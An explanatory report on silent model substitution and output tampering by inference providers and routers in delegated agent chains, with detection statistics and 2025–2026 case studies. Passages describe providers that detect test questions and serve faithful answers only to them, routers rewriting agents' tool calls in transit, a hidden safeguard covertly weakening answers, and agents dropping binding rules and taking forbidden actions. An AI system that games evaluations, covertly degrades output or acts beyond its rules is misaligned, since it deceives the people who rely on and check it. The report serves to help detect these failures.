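# Silent model substitution and output tampering in chains of AI agents

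## How a delegated task reaches a model, and what the caller can see

Silent model substitution means serving a different AI model from the one the customer asked for, without telling the customer. Output tampering means changing a model's answer after it is produced, or secretly altering how the model answers. Anyone who rents a language model over the internet runs both risks. They are harder to notice when the customer is an AI agent, because agents now hand parts of their work to other agents, which rent their models from companies the first agent never deals with. A person who reads a chatbot's answers every day may notice that they have become worse, but a program that receives a finished report from another company's program has much less evidence that anything has changed.

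### Agents, tool calls and sub-agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a web page or run a program on its own. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it do such things. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an agent as a model "autonomously using tools in a loop".

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how a model uses tools. With each request, the agent's software sends the model a list of available tools and the inputs each one takes. The model can reply with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software then runs the tool and sends the model a second request with the result added, and the model either answers or calls another tool. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model replies with a call to a weather tool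 with "Paris" as the location, and the developer's code looks up the temperature. The model writes the sentence that the user reads only after the second request.

A tool call is text until software acts on it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that if someone changes the text on its way to the agent, the agent executes the changed version. They consider coding agents the most serious case, because their tools run commands on the developer's own machine with the developer's authority.

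A sub-agent does a task for another agent, the calling agent, and may delegate parts of it further. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans the work and starts several sub-agents, each with its own context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Each sub-agent searches separately and returns condensed findings. In Anthropic's internal test in 2025, a lead agent on Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%.

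Anthropic runs all of those agents itself. When the agents belong to different companies, the caller gets less information. Many firms connect their agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google published in 2025 and that more than 150 organizations now support, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). The caller first fetches an "agent card", a small file that gives the other agent's name, skills, network addresses and login method. It then sends a task and gets back a task number, a series of states such as "working" and "completed", and the result. The protocol does not expose the other agent's internals. Ghumare writes that "you do not get its tools, its memory, its model". A seller could still write the model's name in the card's free-text description, but Ghumare's sample cards have no dedicated field for it.

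### Why companies buy agents and model access from others

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies an idea from the economics of firms to AI agents. An agent with a task can do the work itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, give it to an outside agent that has earned its trust, or give it to an unfamiliar one. These options differ in expected cost and in how confident the agent can be of the result. Using an outside agent saves the expense of building the capability internally, but it creates a principal-agent problem, in which the party doing the work has interests of its own and can withhold information from the party paying for it. How much this matters depends on how easily the buyer can check the result. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but open-ended research is hard to check, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that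 its buyer needs either a highly trusted supplier or expensive oversight.

Firms that sell sub-agents usually rent large models from other companies, because the hardware needed to run them is expensive. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights, the numbers produced by training, which take up 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) puts the minimum hardware for this at two 80-gigabyte graphics processors. A company that rents out models, called an inference provider, runs them on its own machines and charges by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one.

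Any company with the hardware can become a provider of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six such models across competing providers and found that prices for the same model differed by up to a factor of 8.8. More expensive providers were consistently faster, but price hardly predicted accuracy (median rank correlation +0.05). Buyers still have good reason to consider price, since Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats.

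Routers, also called gateways, sit between customers and providers and forward each request to one of many providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists their attractions for developers, including one address for every model, easier management of access keys, lower cost, and a backup when a model is down. OpenRouter, one of the larger routers, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

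### One task, followed down and back

Suppose a maker of electric bicycles wants to know which of its battery suppliers face new export rules. Its planning agent delegates the question to a sub-agent sold by a research firm. The sub-agent needs 20 steps. In each step it sends one request to a model and acts on the reply, perhaps by running a search, opening a document or drafting a paragraph. The research firm's contract names the model, an open-weight one with 70 billion parameters. This is the claimed model. The sub-agent sends its requests through a router, which picks an inference provider. The bicycle maker has a contract only with the research firm, not with anyone else in this delegation chain.

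Suppose the sub-agent is at step 7 and has just opened a supplier's annual report. Its software combines the instructions, the list of tools, the history of the first six steps and the report's text, adds the name of the claimed model, and sends everything to the router. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the router checks the caller's key, selects one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. When the answer arrives, the router relays the text and records the number of tokens for billing.

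According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router by default skips providers with significant outages in the last 30 seconds, then picks at random from the cheapest of the rest, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A provider that charges $1 per million tokens is nine times as likely to get the request as one that charges $3. If the chosen provider fails, the router tries another. Steps 7 and 8 of the same task may run on different companies' machines under the same model name, unless the research firm has told the router to use only one provider.

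The provider runs a model on the text and sends back the model's answer, which in this example is a tool call for a search on one export regulation. The router passes the answer to the sub-agent, which runs the search and moves on to step 8. After step 20, the planning agent receives a report.

| Hop | Who holds the plain text | Who pays whom | What comes back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent to sub-agent | Bicycle maker and research firm: the task and the report | Bicycle maker pays research firm, for the task | Task number, states, finished report |
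| Sub-agent to router | Research firm and router: all 20 prompts and answers, including tool calls | Research firm pays router, by the token | An answer or tool call, with a token count |
| Router to inference provider | Router and whichever provider it picked: the prompts and answers of the steps sent there | Router pays provider, by the token | An answer or tool call, with a token count |
| Provider to its own machines | Provider | Nobody; the provider bears the cost of hardware and power | Tokens from whatever model the machines run |

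The planning agent, at the top of the chain, receives the least information. Unless the research firm shares its records, the bicycle maker can't see any of the 20 requests or the names of the router and providers. The research firm has the full text of every answer, but it still relies solely on the router to report where each answer came from.

Encryption does not close this gap. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" web addresses, keeps outsiders from reading a message in transit and lets the receiver detect any change to it, but only over a single connection. The internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) warns that the path between a client and an application may consist of several independent TLS connections, in which case TLS cannot guarantee the message's integrity from end to end.

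The bicycle maker's task crosses three encrypted connections. The planning agent's connection ends at the research firm. The sub-agent's ends at the router, which decrypts the request and opens a new connection to the provider. Xie and colleagues stress that routers are meant to work this way, and that the router holds the whole exchange as plain text for the duration of each request. A router could rewrite the answer to step 7 and deliver it over a valid encrypted connection, and the agent could not tell the substitute from the provider's answer. Fu and colleagues recount that researchers have caught a few routers rewriting answers. Xie and colleagues propose a router that handles the text inside sealed hardware, which the client checks before it sends anything. Even an untouched connection to the provider would not show which model answered, because a TLS certificate identifies only the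 server at the other end.

### Why the same model gives different answers

The research firm can't reliably check the provider by sending the prompt from step 7 to a trusted copy of the claimed model and comparing the two answers word for word. The answers would almost always differ, even if the provider were honest.

At each position in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Drawing a token this way is called sampling. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.06. The probabilities of all the answers a model could give to a prompt form its output distribution, and any single answer is one draw from it. Some providers also return the logarithms of the token probabilities, called log probabilities.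 In this example they are about −0.11 for "Canberra" and −2.81 for "Sydney". Log probabilities are convenient because adding them up over the tokens gives the log probability of the whole answer. They also give the caller more information than the text does, since two models may both write "Canberra" but assign it quite different probabilities.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. A busy server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the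 additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that in Thinking Machines' tests, 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter model produced 80 different outputs, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change answers.

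A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a changed model. A useful test has to compare output distributions, which takes many answers.

### Quantization

Quantization is a common change that leaves a model neither clearly the same nor clearly different. It stores the weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits per number instead of 16. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, this cuts the weights from 140 gigabytes to 35, so they fit on one processor instead of two.

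*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects public measurements for mid-sized open models. Four-bit storage shrank one 14-billion-parameter model from about 28 gigabytes to 10 and made it 2.12 times as fast when it served one request at a time. Another model, serving 256 requests at once, became only 1.02 times as fast, though the memory saving remained. Accuracy fell modestly, by between 0.43 and 1.43 percentage points on the full MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by up to about four points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

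Many providers openly quantize their models. OpenRouter lets customers restrict requests to particular precision levels, although one of the listed levels is "unknown". He and colleagues found that even providers with the same quantization label can differ sharply in accuracy.

### False alarms and missed cases

Small losses like these are hard to distinguish from chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical amount it varies by chance, is √(p(1−p)/n). Kadvani and colleagues calculate a standard error of about 3.9 points for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. One 4-bit model in the results they collected scored 6.1 points higher on HumanEval than the full-precision original, which is far more likely to be noise than an improvement.

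A test for a swapped model has a false-positive rate, which is the chance that it raises an alarm when the provider is serving the claimed model, and a statistical power, which is the chance that it raises an alarm when the provider is serving a different one. Suppose the research firm knows that the claimed model gets 80% of a certain kind of question right. It sends 200 of these questions through the router and decides to complain if it gets 150 or fewer correct answers. The false-positive rate is then about 5%. If the provider has switched to a version that gets 76% right, a loss about as large as the worst on GSM8K, the test has a power of only about 40%. For a version that gets 79% right, the power is roughly 10%.

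The firm could raise the score below which it complains, which would catch more switches but also accuse more honest providers. The other way to catch more switches is to ask more questions, which quickly gets expensive. The firm would need about 10,000 questions to catch the one-point loss four times out of five at the same 5% false-positive rate.

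## What counts as substitution or tampering

If the research firm sent its 10,000 questions and found the one-point loss, it would know that the provider's answers differ from the claimed model's, but not why. The provider might have switched to a smaller model, stored the claimed model at 4-bit precision, or installed a faulty software update. It might also have announced the change in an email that nobody at the research firm read. Only some of these acts break a promise, so the definitions have to start from what the provider promised.

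### What a model name promises

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats a provider's offer as a claim with five parts, C = (m, ν, q, φ, E). Here m is the model family, ν the checkpoint (one saved version of the weights), q the numerical precision, φ the settings for sampling and serving answers, and E the behavior of the interface, such as the format of tool calls. A service can depart from its claim in any of these parts. Wu and colleagues stress that text alone cannot prove which part changed, or whether anyone changed it on purpose.

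Most offers specify only some of the parts, and a model name often specifies less than it seems to. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek assigned the name "deepseek-chat" to eleven successive models, according to its *Change Log* (2026). A customer who requests "deepseek-chat" has bought whatever model currently has that name. The newer name "deepseek-flash" works the same way. On October 17, 2026, DeepSeek assigned it to an updated model at the same price, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 36.8 to 42.6.

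Some developers also sell access to models under names tied to a fixed version. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes "snapshots" that let a customer lock in one version so that its behavior stays consistent. Replacing the model behind a snapshot breaks that promise of consistency, while an update to "deepseek-flash" breaks no such promise.

### Substitution and dilution

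Substitution in the strict sense affects every request. If the provider secretly switches models on only a fraction ε of requests, that is dilution. Let P be the claimed model's output distribution and R the substitute's. If the provider picks the requests to substitute at random, the customer's answers come from the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

The provider is honest at ε = 0 and has replaced the model completely at ε = 1. Subtracting P from both sides gives Q − P = ε(R − P), so dilution multiplies every difference between the two models by ε.

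In the research firm's test, the claimed model gets 80% of questions right and the cheaper version 76%. A provider that uses the cheaper version on a quarter of requests will score 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 76 = 79%. Catching this one-point loss takes about 10,000 questions, compared with about 650 if the provider used the cheaper version every time. The number of questions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the loss in accuracy, so a provider that substitutes on a quarter of requests takes about 16 times as many questions to catch and still keeps a quarter of the savings.

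Providers don't have to choose at random, though. Wu and colleagues describe selective routing, in which a classifier h sorts each request x:

Q(· | x) = P(· | x) if h(x) = 1, and R(· | x) if h(x) = 0

Under this rule ε depends on what a customer asks, so it can be 0 for one customer and 1 for another.

### Quantization, tampering and false metadata

Undisclosed quantization means serving the same model family and version at a lower precision without making this clear to the customer. If the seller names no precision, the natural baseline is the precision at which the developer released the model. Wu and colleagues mention the official deployment guide for Kimi K2, an open-weight model, which describes 8-bit weights. Serving Kimi K2 at 8 bits therefore doesn't lower its precision, but serving a 16-bit model at 8 bits does.

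Output tampering can happen after the model has answered, such as when a router swaps one web address for another in a sub-agent's next tool call. It can also happen earlier, such as when a provider secretly adds instructions to the customer's prompt. In both cases the right weights may have run, so proof of which weights the machine loaded would not expose the tampering.

False metadata means that the records sent with an answer misstate what produced it. Responses usually include a field with the model's name, but the provider fills it in, so Wu and colleagues keep such fields as evidence without assuming they are true. A reseller that passes off a cheap model as an expensive one would normally need false metadata, because the cheap model's real name would reveal the substitution. But a company can switch models and still fill in the field correctly, as OpenAI did in February 2026.

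### Five kinds of provider behavior

Wu and colleagues sort providers into five classes, which they describe as increasingly adversarial:

- Operational deviation: an honest provider runs the claimed weights, but its serving software, batching, numerical code or way of splitting text into tokens differs from the reference.
- Undisclosed quantization: the provider serves a lower-precision version, such as 8-bit or 4-bit, and leaves the customer unaware of it.
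- Intermittent fidelity degradation: a mixed pool of machines, or a router whose choices vary over time, usually serves something close to the claim but occasionally something much altered.
- Substitution or metadata forgery: the provider serves another checkpoint or another model, and may return the requested name anyway.
- Adaptive selective routing: the provider guesses which requests are tests, answers those with the faithful model and sends the rest to a cheaper or altered one. It may also store answers to known test questions or train the substitute to imitate the claimed model on them.

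The order is useful for planning a test, since each class is generally harder to catch than the one before. It is less useful for judging a provider afterward, because intermittent degradation, for instance, can be unintentional. One badly configured machine could leave the same trace in a customer's data as a provider swapping in a weaker model at busy hours.

The five classes also leave out model changes that are disclosed to customers. In an announced retirement, the seller tells customers in advance that a model will be withdrawn and what will handle requests made under its name. In a disclosed fallback, a second model answers when the first is blocked or unavailable, and the customer is told along with the answer. A test that only compares answers would still flag both.

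Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how hard it is in practice to decide what counts as substitution or tampering. For each case, it helps to ask whether the model changed, whether the company told its users, whether the change mattered, and whether anyone intended it.

### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

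One was a routing error that, from August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers accidentally sent more traffic there. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Because the routing was "sticky", follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

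The other two bugs affected how the software picked tokens. A misconfiguration on August 25 occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. A separate compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on the batch size and on unrelated operations on the same machine, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

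Anthropic described the wrong servers as having a different configuration and did not mention different weights. On this account, the serving settings changed but the model family and version did not, so the episode was intermittent degradation rather than dilution. If those servers had held another checkpoint, it would have been accidental dilution. The damage was real in either case, and users learned the cause only afterwards. Anthropic began to investigate only in late August because its evaluations had missed the problem.

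Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nobody outside the company can confirm that in general, but the denial is easy to believe for these bugs, since stray Thai words in the output save no money and Anthropic fixed the compiler problem with a slightly less efficient method. Still, someone who tested Sonnet 4 on August 31 could have found a real difference in behavior and wrongly concluded that Anthropic had swapped the model.

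### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2

The model definitely changed in OpenAI's case. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, was the first that the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers check for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

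On February 12, 2026, a user who had been working with Codex since the morning noticed that it had suddenly become much slower and felt very different. The user turned on detailed logs, found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model name field, and asked on Hacker News whether others had seen the same thing, in a post titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

At first, users could see little besides the response logs, which named the model that had answered. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a participant passed on a statement that the company still only planned to add notifications to its Codex products. OpenAI's documentation later described a notice in the test version of its command-line tool, with all other versions to follow "in the next few days". *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April users saw a notice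 in the command-line tool or the app, and that the logs still named the model.

Developers who called GPT-5.3-Codex through OpenAI's API were treated differently. Under the policy quoted in the forum thread, the API would return an error with the code "cyber_policy" if traffic looked too suspicious. A program can distinguish that error from an answer by GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI intended the rerouting as a safety measure, but it didn't intend every instance, because the classifiers also flagged ordinary work. Vaughan counts dozens of reports of false positives on Codex's public issue tracker. Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed. For such a user, ε is 1, even if it is close to zero across all customers.

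It is less clear how much the switch hurt users. The February post is one person's impression, and slowness can have many causes. But the log entry shows which model OpenAI reported, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to report GPT-5.2 falsely. For users whose software showed no notice, this was silent substitution, even though the metadata was correct. The log is good evidence afterwards, but it is a poor way to notify users because they have to turn it on first. OpenAI has since changed the procedure for some requests to GPT-5.6. Users may see a message that extra safety checks are needed, with the option to retry on a faster model that may be less capable.

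### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but adds safeguards for general use. From the first day, when a request touched on dangerous cybersecurity or biology, the apps sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user.

A further safeguard was not. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them or designing AI chips. The blogger Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the passage from the original system card, the long safety document that Anthropic publishes with each model. Anthropic wrote there that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. It would instead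 limit Claude's effectiveness through methods such as these:

- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives;
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity while it runs, to push its behavior in some direction;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves most of the model as it was.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If 0.1% of organizations received all of the weakened answers and each made an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would be affected. The share would be lower if they were heavy users, and the true figure isn't public. This has the same structure as selective routing by a cheating provider, except that the classifier looks for a topic instead of a test.

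Anthropic gave separate reasons for the limit and for hiding it. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company said it worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker, and noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models. It explained the secrecy in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic believed it could ship one quickly with very few false positives.

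Hiding the intervention can make probing harder, since someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the request and try again, while someone who gets a mediocre answer may just give up. But it also hides the intervention from honest users. A researcher whom the classifier flags by mistake can't appeal or take the question to another model, and may build on the bad answer. Outsiders also can't check that false positives are rare, because the people affected don't know they were flagged.

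Most critics objected to the secrecy, and several also objected to the limit itself. Goldman (2026) collected many of their comments for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way and considered the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case of those who regard AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared for academic research. *Claude Fable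 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is milder, arguing that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help rivals build frontier models and that its serious mistake was not telling the user.

Within about two days, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, like those for cybersecurity and biology. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. API requests now fail with a stated reason unless the developer has opted in to a fallback, in which case the response records the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that in the apps, with the newer Fable 5.2, users see a notice of the switch, the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and users can turn off automatic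 switching.

The hidden version fits the definition of output tampering better than that of substitution. Prompt modification and steering don't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does, but Anthropic still presented the result as Fable 5 and intended it to behave normally on everything else. This was apparently not trivial, since Anthropic disclosed in the revised card that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures.

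It is harder to say whether Anthropic told its users. It published the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document, so anyone who read that page knew that Anthropic would weaken some answers, but had no way to tell which ones. Publishing the policy was much better than saying nothing, because it allowed the public to criticize the practice, and that criticism ended it. But it didn't help users decide whether to trust a particular answer.

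The visible fallbacks offer an unusual chance to test the mixture formula, because Anthropic published all the scores needed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 triggered a safeguard and handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. With ε = 0.209, the formula predicts 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%, but Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Some of the gap may be chance, since there were 445 attempts per model. There is also good reason to expect an error, because the attempts that triggered safeguards weren't a random sample and Opus 4.8 had to take over in the middle of a task.

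### DeepSeek's plan for V4 Pro

On September 10, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out its large model V4 Pro. From 04:00 UTC on September 14, all requests for "deepseek-v4-pro" would go to the new and smaller V4.1 Flash, at the lower Flash price, until a V4.1 Pro was ready. The company also emailed its customers, inviting them to report any problems they found when comparing the two models. The Hacker News user lionkor (2026) posted the full email in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. News reports such as TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) described the plan, and a reader could easily conclude that it went ahead.

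DeepSeek did not carry out its plan to redirect V4 Pro requests. It now notes in its change log that, in response to user demand, V4 Pro will remain available after September 14 with billing unchanged. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) confirms that the company reversed the plan before the deadline. DeepSeek did make a smaller redirection, which it announced on the day. It retired the older V4 Flash and for now sends requests under that name to V4.1 Flash.

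DeepSeek's plan to replace V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash would have been an announced retirement if it had gone ahead. DeepSeek gave customers four days' notice and named the replacement, which would have lowered their bills. At peak hours, V4 Pro costs $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens, while V4.1 Flash costs $0.30 and $1.20. A provider that made the same switch secretly would presumably have kept charging the Pro price.

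Four days is short for a company that has to retest its products, though, and the switch would have mattered to some of them. DeepSeek told customers that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro on all key metrics, including performance. Its own published scores are more mixed:

| Test | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 87.9 | 90.6 |
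| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 42.7 | 36.8 |

The switch would probably have helped a coding agent, but it might have hurt the battery research firm's sub-agent if that sub-agent relied on the model's training without looking things up.

### Which conditions are necessary

Set side by side, the cases separate the conditions fairly well:

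| Case | Did the model change? | Did users know? | Did it matter? | Did the company intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bugs, 2025 | Apparently not; the serving software did | Only afterwards | Yes | No, by its own account |
| GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 | Yes | At first only from logs | Probably; little evidence | Yes, apart from false positives |
| Fable 5, hidden safeguard | Same model, altered | They could know the policy, but not which answers | Yes, by design | Yes |
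| Fable 5, cyber and biology fallbacks | Yes | Yes, each time | Yes, by design | Yes |
| V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash | It would have | Yes, four days ahead | It would have, depending on the task | Yes, then withdrawn |

An act is silent substitution if it meets three conditions. First, the seller has made a claim about the model that is specific enough to be false, such as naming a version. Second, a different model answers the request. Third, the seller has not disclosed this by the time the answer arrives, in a place where the customer or its software would normally look. Dilution is silent substitution on some of the requests. In undisclosed quantization, the seller makes a specific claim about the model's precision, runs it at a different precision, and fails to disclose this in the same way.

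Substitution and tampering count even when they cause no harm. A customer who pays for V4 Pro but is secretly given V4.1 Flash has not received what they paid for, even if their programs work better. They may have tested V4 Pro for a particular weakness, or need to reproduce last month's results. Requiring harm would also let the provider decide which model is better, and DeepSeek's scores show how much that depends on the task.

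Substitution does not require intent either, though this is more debatable. Whether the provider committed fraud or loaded the wrong file by mistake, the customer receives the same answers and needs the same remedy, which is to find out and get the right model back. A definition that included intent would also be nearly useless to a tester, who sees only the answers. Because "substitution" can sound like an accusation, which seems unfair to a provider that made a mistake, it is better to use the word only for what happened and to treat deception as a further charge that needs separate evidence, such as internal messages, billing records or deliberately false metadata. Selective routing that singles out tests comes closest to showing intent from the outside, because a provider is unlikely to build a detector for test questions by accident.

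Output tampering, by contrast, is deliberate by definition. Anthropic's misconfigured servers put Thai words into English answers by accident, so that was not tampering. The person or company must intend to change the answer but need not intend harm. Anthropic's hidden safeguard counts as tampering even though the company believed it made the world safer.

The condition about telling the customer is harder to apply in a delegation chain, because each seller normally tells only its own customer. Suppose the research firm had used V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service, its contract with the bicycle maker had promised V4 Pro, and DeepSeek had carried out its plan. DeepSeek would have emailed the research firm. If the firm did nothing, its sub-agent would have kept sending reports that looked the same, and the bicycle maker would have received the work of a model it had not agreed to. The research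 firm would then have made a silent substitution without changing its code, even though DeepSeek had announced the retirement.

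## How a downgrade passes up the chain unnoticed

In that example, the bicycle maker's reports come from a model it never agreed to. If the new model is weaker, whether the bicycle maker notices depends on four conditions:

1. A signal of the change leaves the model layer, which is the provider's machines and any router in front of them.
2. The sub-agent forwards the signal to the calling agent.
3. The calling agent has a baseline, so it knows what the claimed model would normally have produced.
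4. The calling agent has enough samples to tell a real change from chance.

An honest label naming the new model would make the last two conditions unnecessary. If the only signal is a slight drop in quality, all four conditions have to hold.

### Fields that name the model

OpenAI and Anthropic both return the name of the model that answered in a "model" field, which is how a Codex user found in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had answered. Anthropic also reports when a safety classifier declines a request. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a normal response, not an error, with a "stop reason" of "refusal". If the developer has turned on a fallback, a second model answers within the same call. The model field names the second model, a marker in the content shows where it took over, and a usage record lists every attempt with its model and token count.

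After a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. No model has declined those requests, so the answers carry no fallback marker. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) therefore advise developers to rely on the usage record, and warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. In a system with several agents, only the agent whose request the classifier declined switches models, so one report can combine the work of two models.

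All of this helps only if the provider fills in the fields truthfully. An honest router can also hide which model answered. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, lets its operator give a model any name. In an example from LiteLLM's *Response Headers*, the client asks for "my-chat-model", the router sends the request to GPT-6 Luna, and the model field of the response often contains "my-chat-model". The router reports the number of retries and fallbacks in the HTTP headers, so a program that reads only the response body will miss them.

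LiteLLM tried to fix part of this by adding a field that named the model its automatic router had picked. It later removed the field because, according to LiteLLM's *v1.100.0*, common software development kits strip fields they don't recognize, so the name never reached callers. The router can now put the real name in the standard field, but only if the operator turns this on.

A caller could also ask the model what it is. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself "gpt-4o-mini" all ten times, so an honest seller of that model would fail the test every time. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. A family name would not expose a switch from a large model to a smaller one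 in the same family. A dishonest router could also add an instruction telling the model which name to give.

### What the sub-agent passes on

The research firm's sub-agent may receive accurate fields with all 20 answers and still leave every field out of its report. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a similar loss in web research, where some pages block automated visitors. A single agent sees the error and can try another source. When an agent delegates the search, it receives only the sub-agent's final response, so it learns about the error only if that response mentions it. On questions where a page blocked access, single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for the delegating systems. The lost error messages may explain only part of this gap, since the delegating systems were also blocked more often, on 17% to 20% of page visits compared with 13% for single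 agents.

Summaries can also lose facts that the next agent needs. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested how well binding rules survive when one agent hands its work to another, with 48 episodes per condition. After a light summary, the rule lost its binding form in 25% of episodes, but the next agent never broke it, so someone who checked only the outcomes would have missed the change. After a normal handoff, the rule lost its binding form every time, and the next agent took a forbidden action in 54.2% of episodes.

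In another part of the experiment, adding back a single "stop" label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. This suggests that a short, fixed field carries a fact up the chain better than a summary does, and signed receipts build on the same idea. A remark that step 7 ran on a different model would probably be even easier to lose than a rule, because nobody has told the sub-agent that a model change matters.

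Retries also hide the failed tool calls that could reveal a downgrade. Suppose the weaker model garbles 3% of its tool calls, and the sub-agent's software tries each call up to three times. If the failures are independent, all three attempts fail only about 0.003% of the time, and the caller sees a completed task that took slightly longer. But the software can only retry failures it recognizes, such as a badly formed tool call, so a wrong conclusion in a well-formed sentence goes into the report without a retry.

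Even a visible failure can be misleading. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, notes that a refused request typically scores zero, just like a genuine failure at the task. The software can record every fallback during a test, including those inside sub-agents. The bicycle maker has no such record, because the research firm's software makes the model calls.

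### Nothing to compare with

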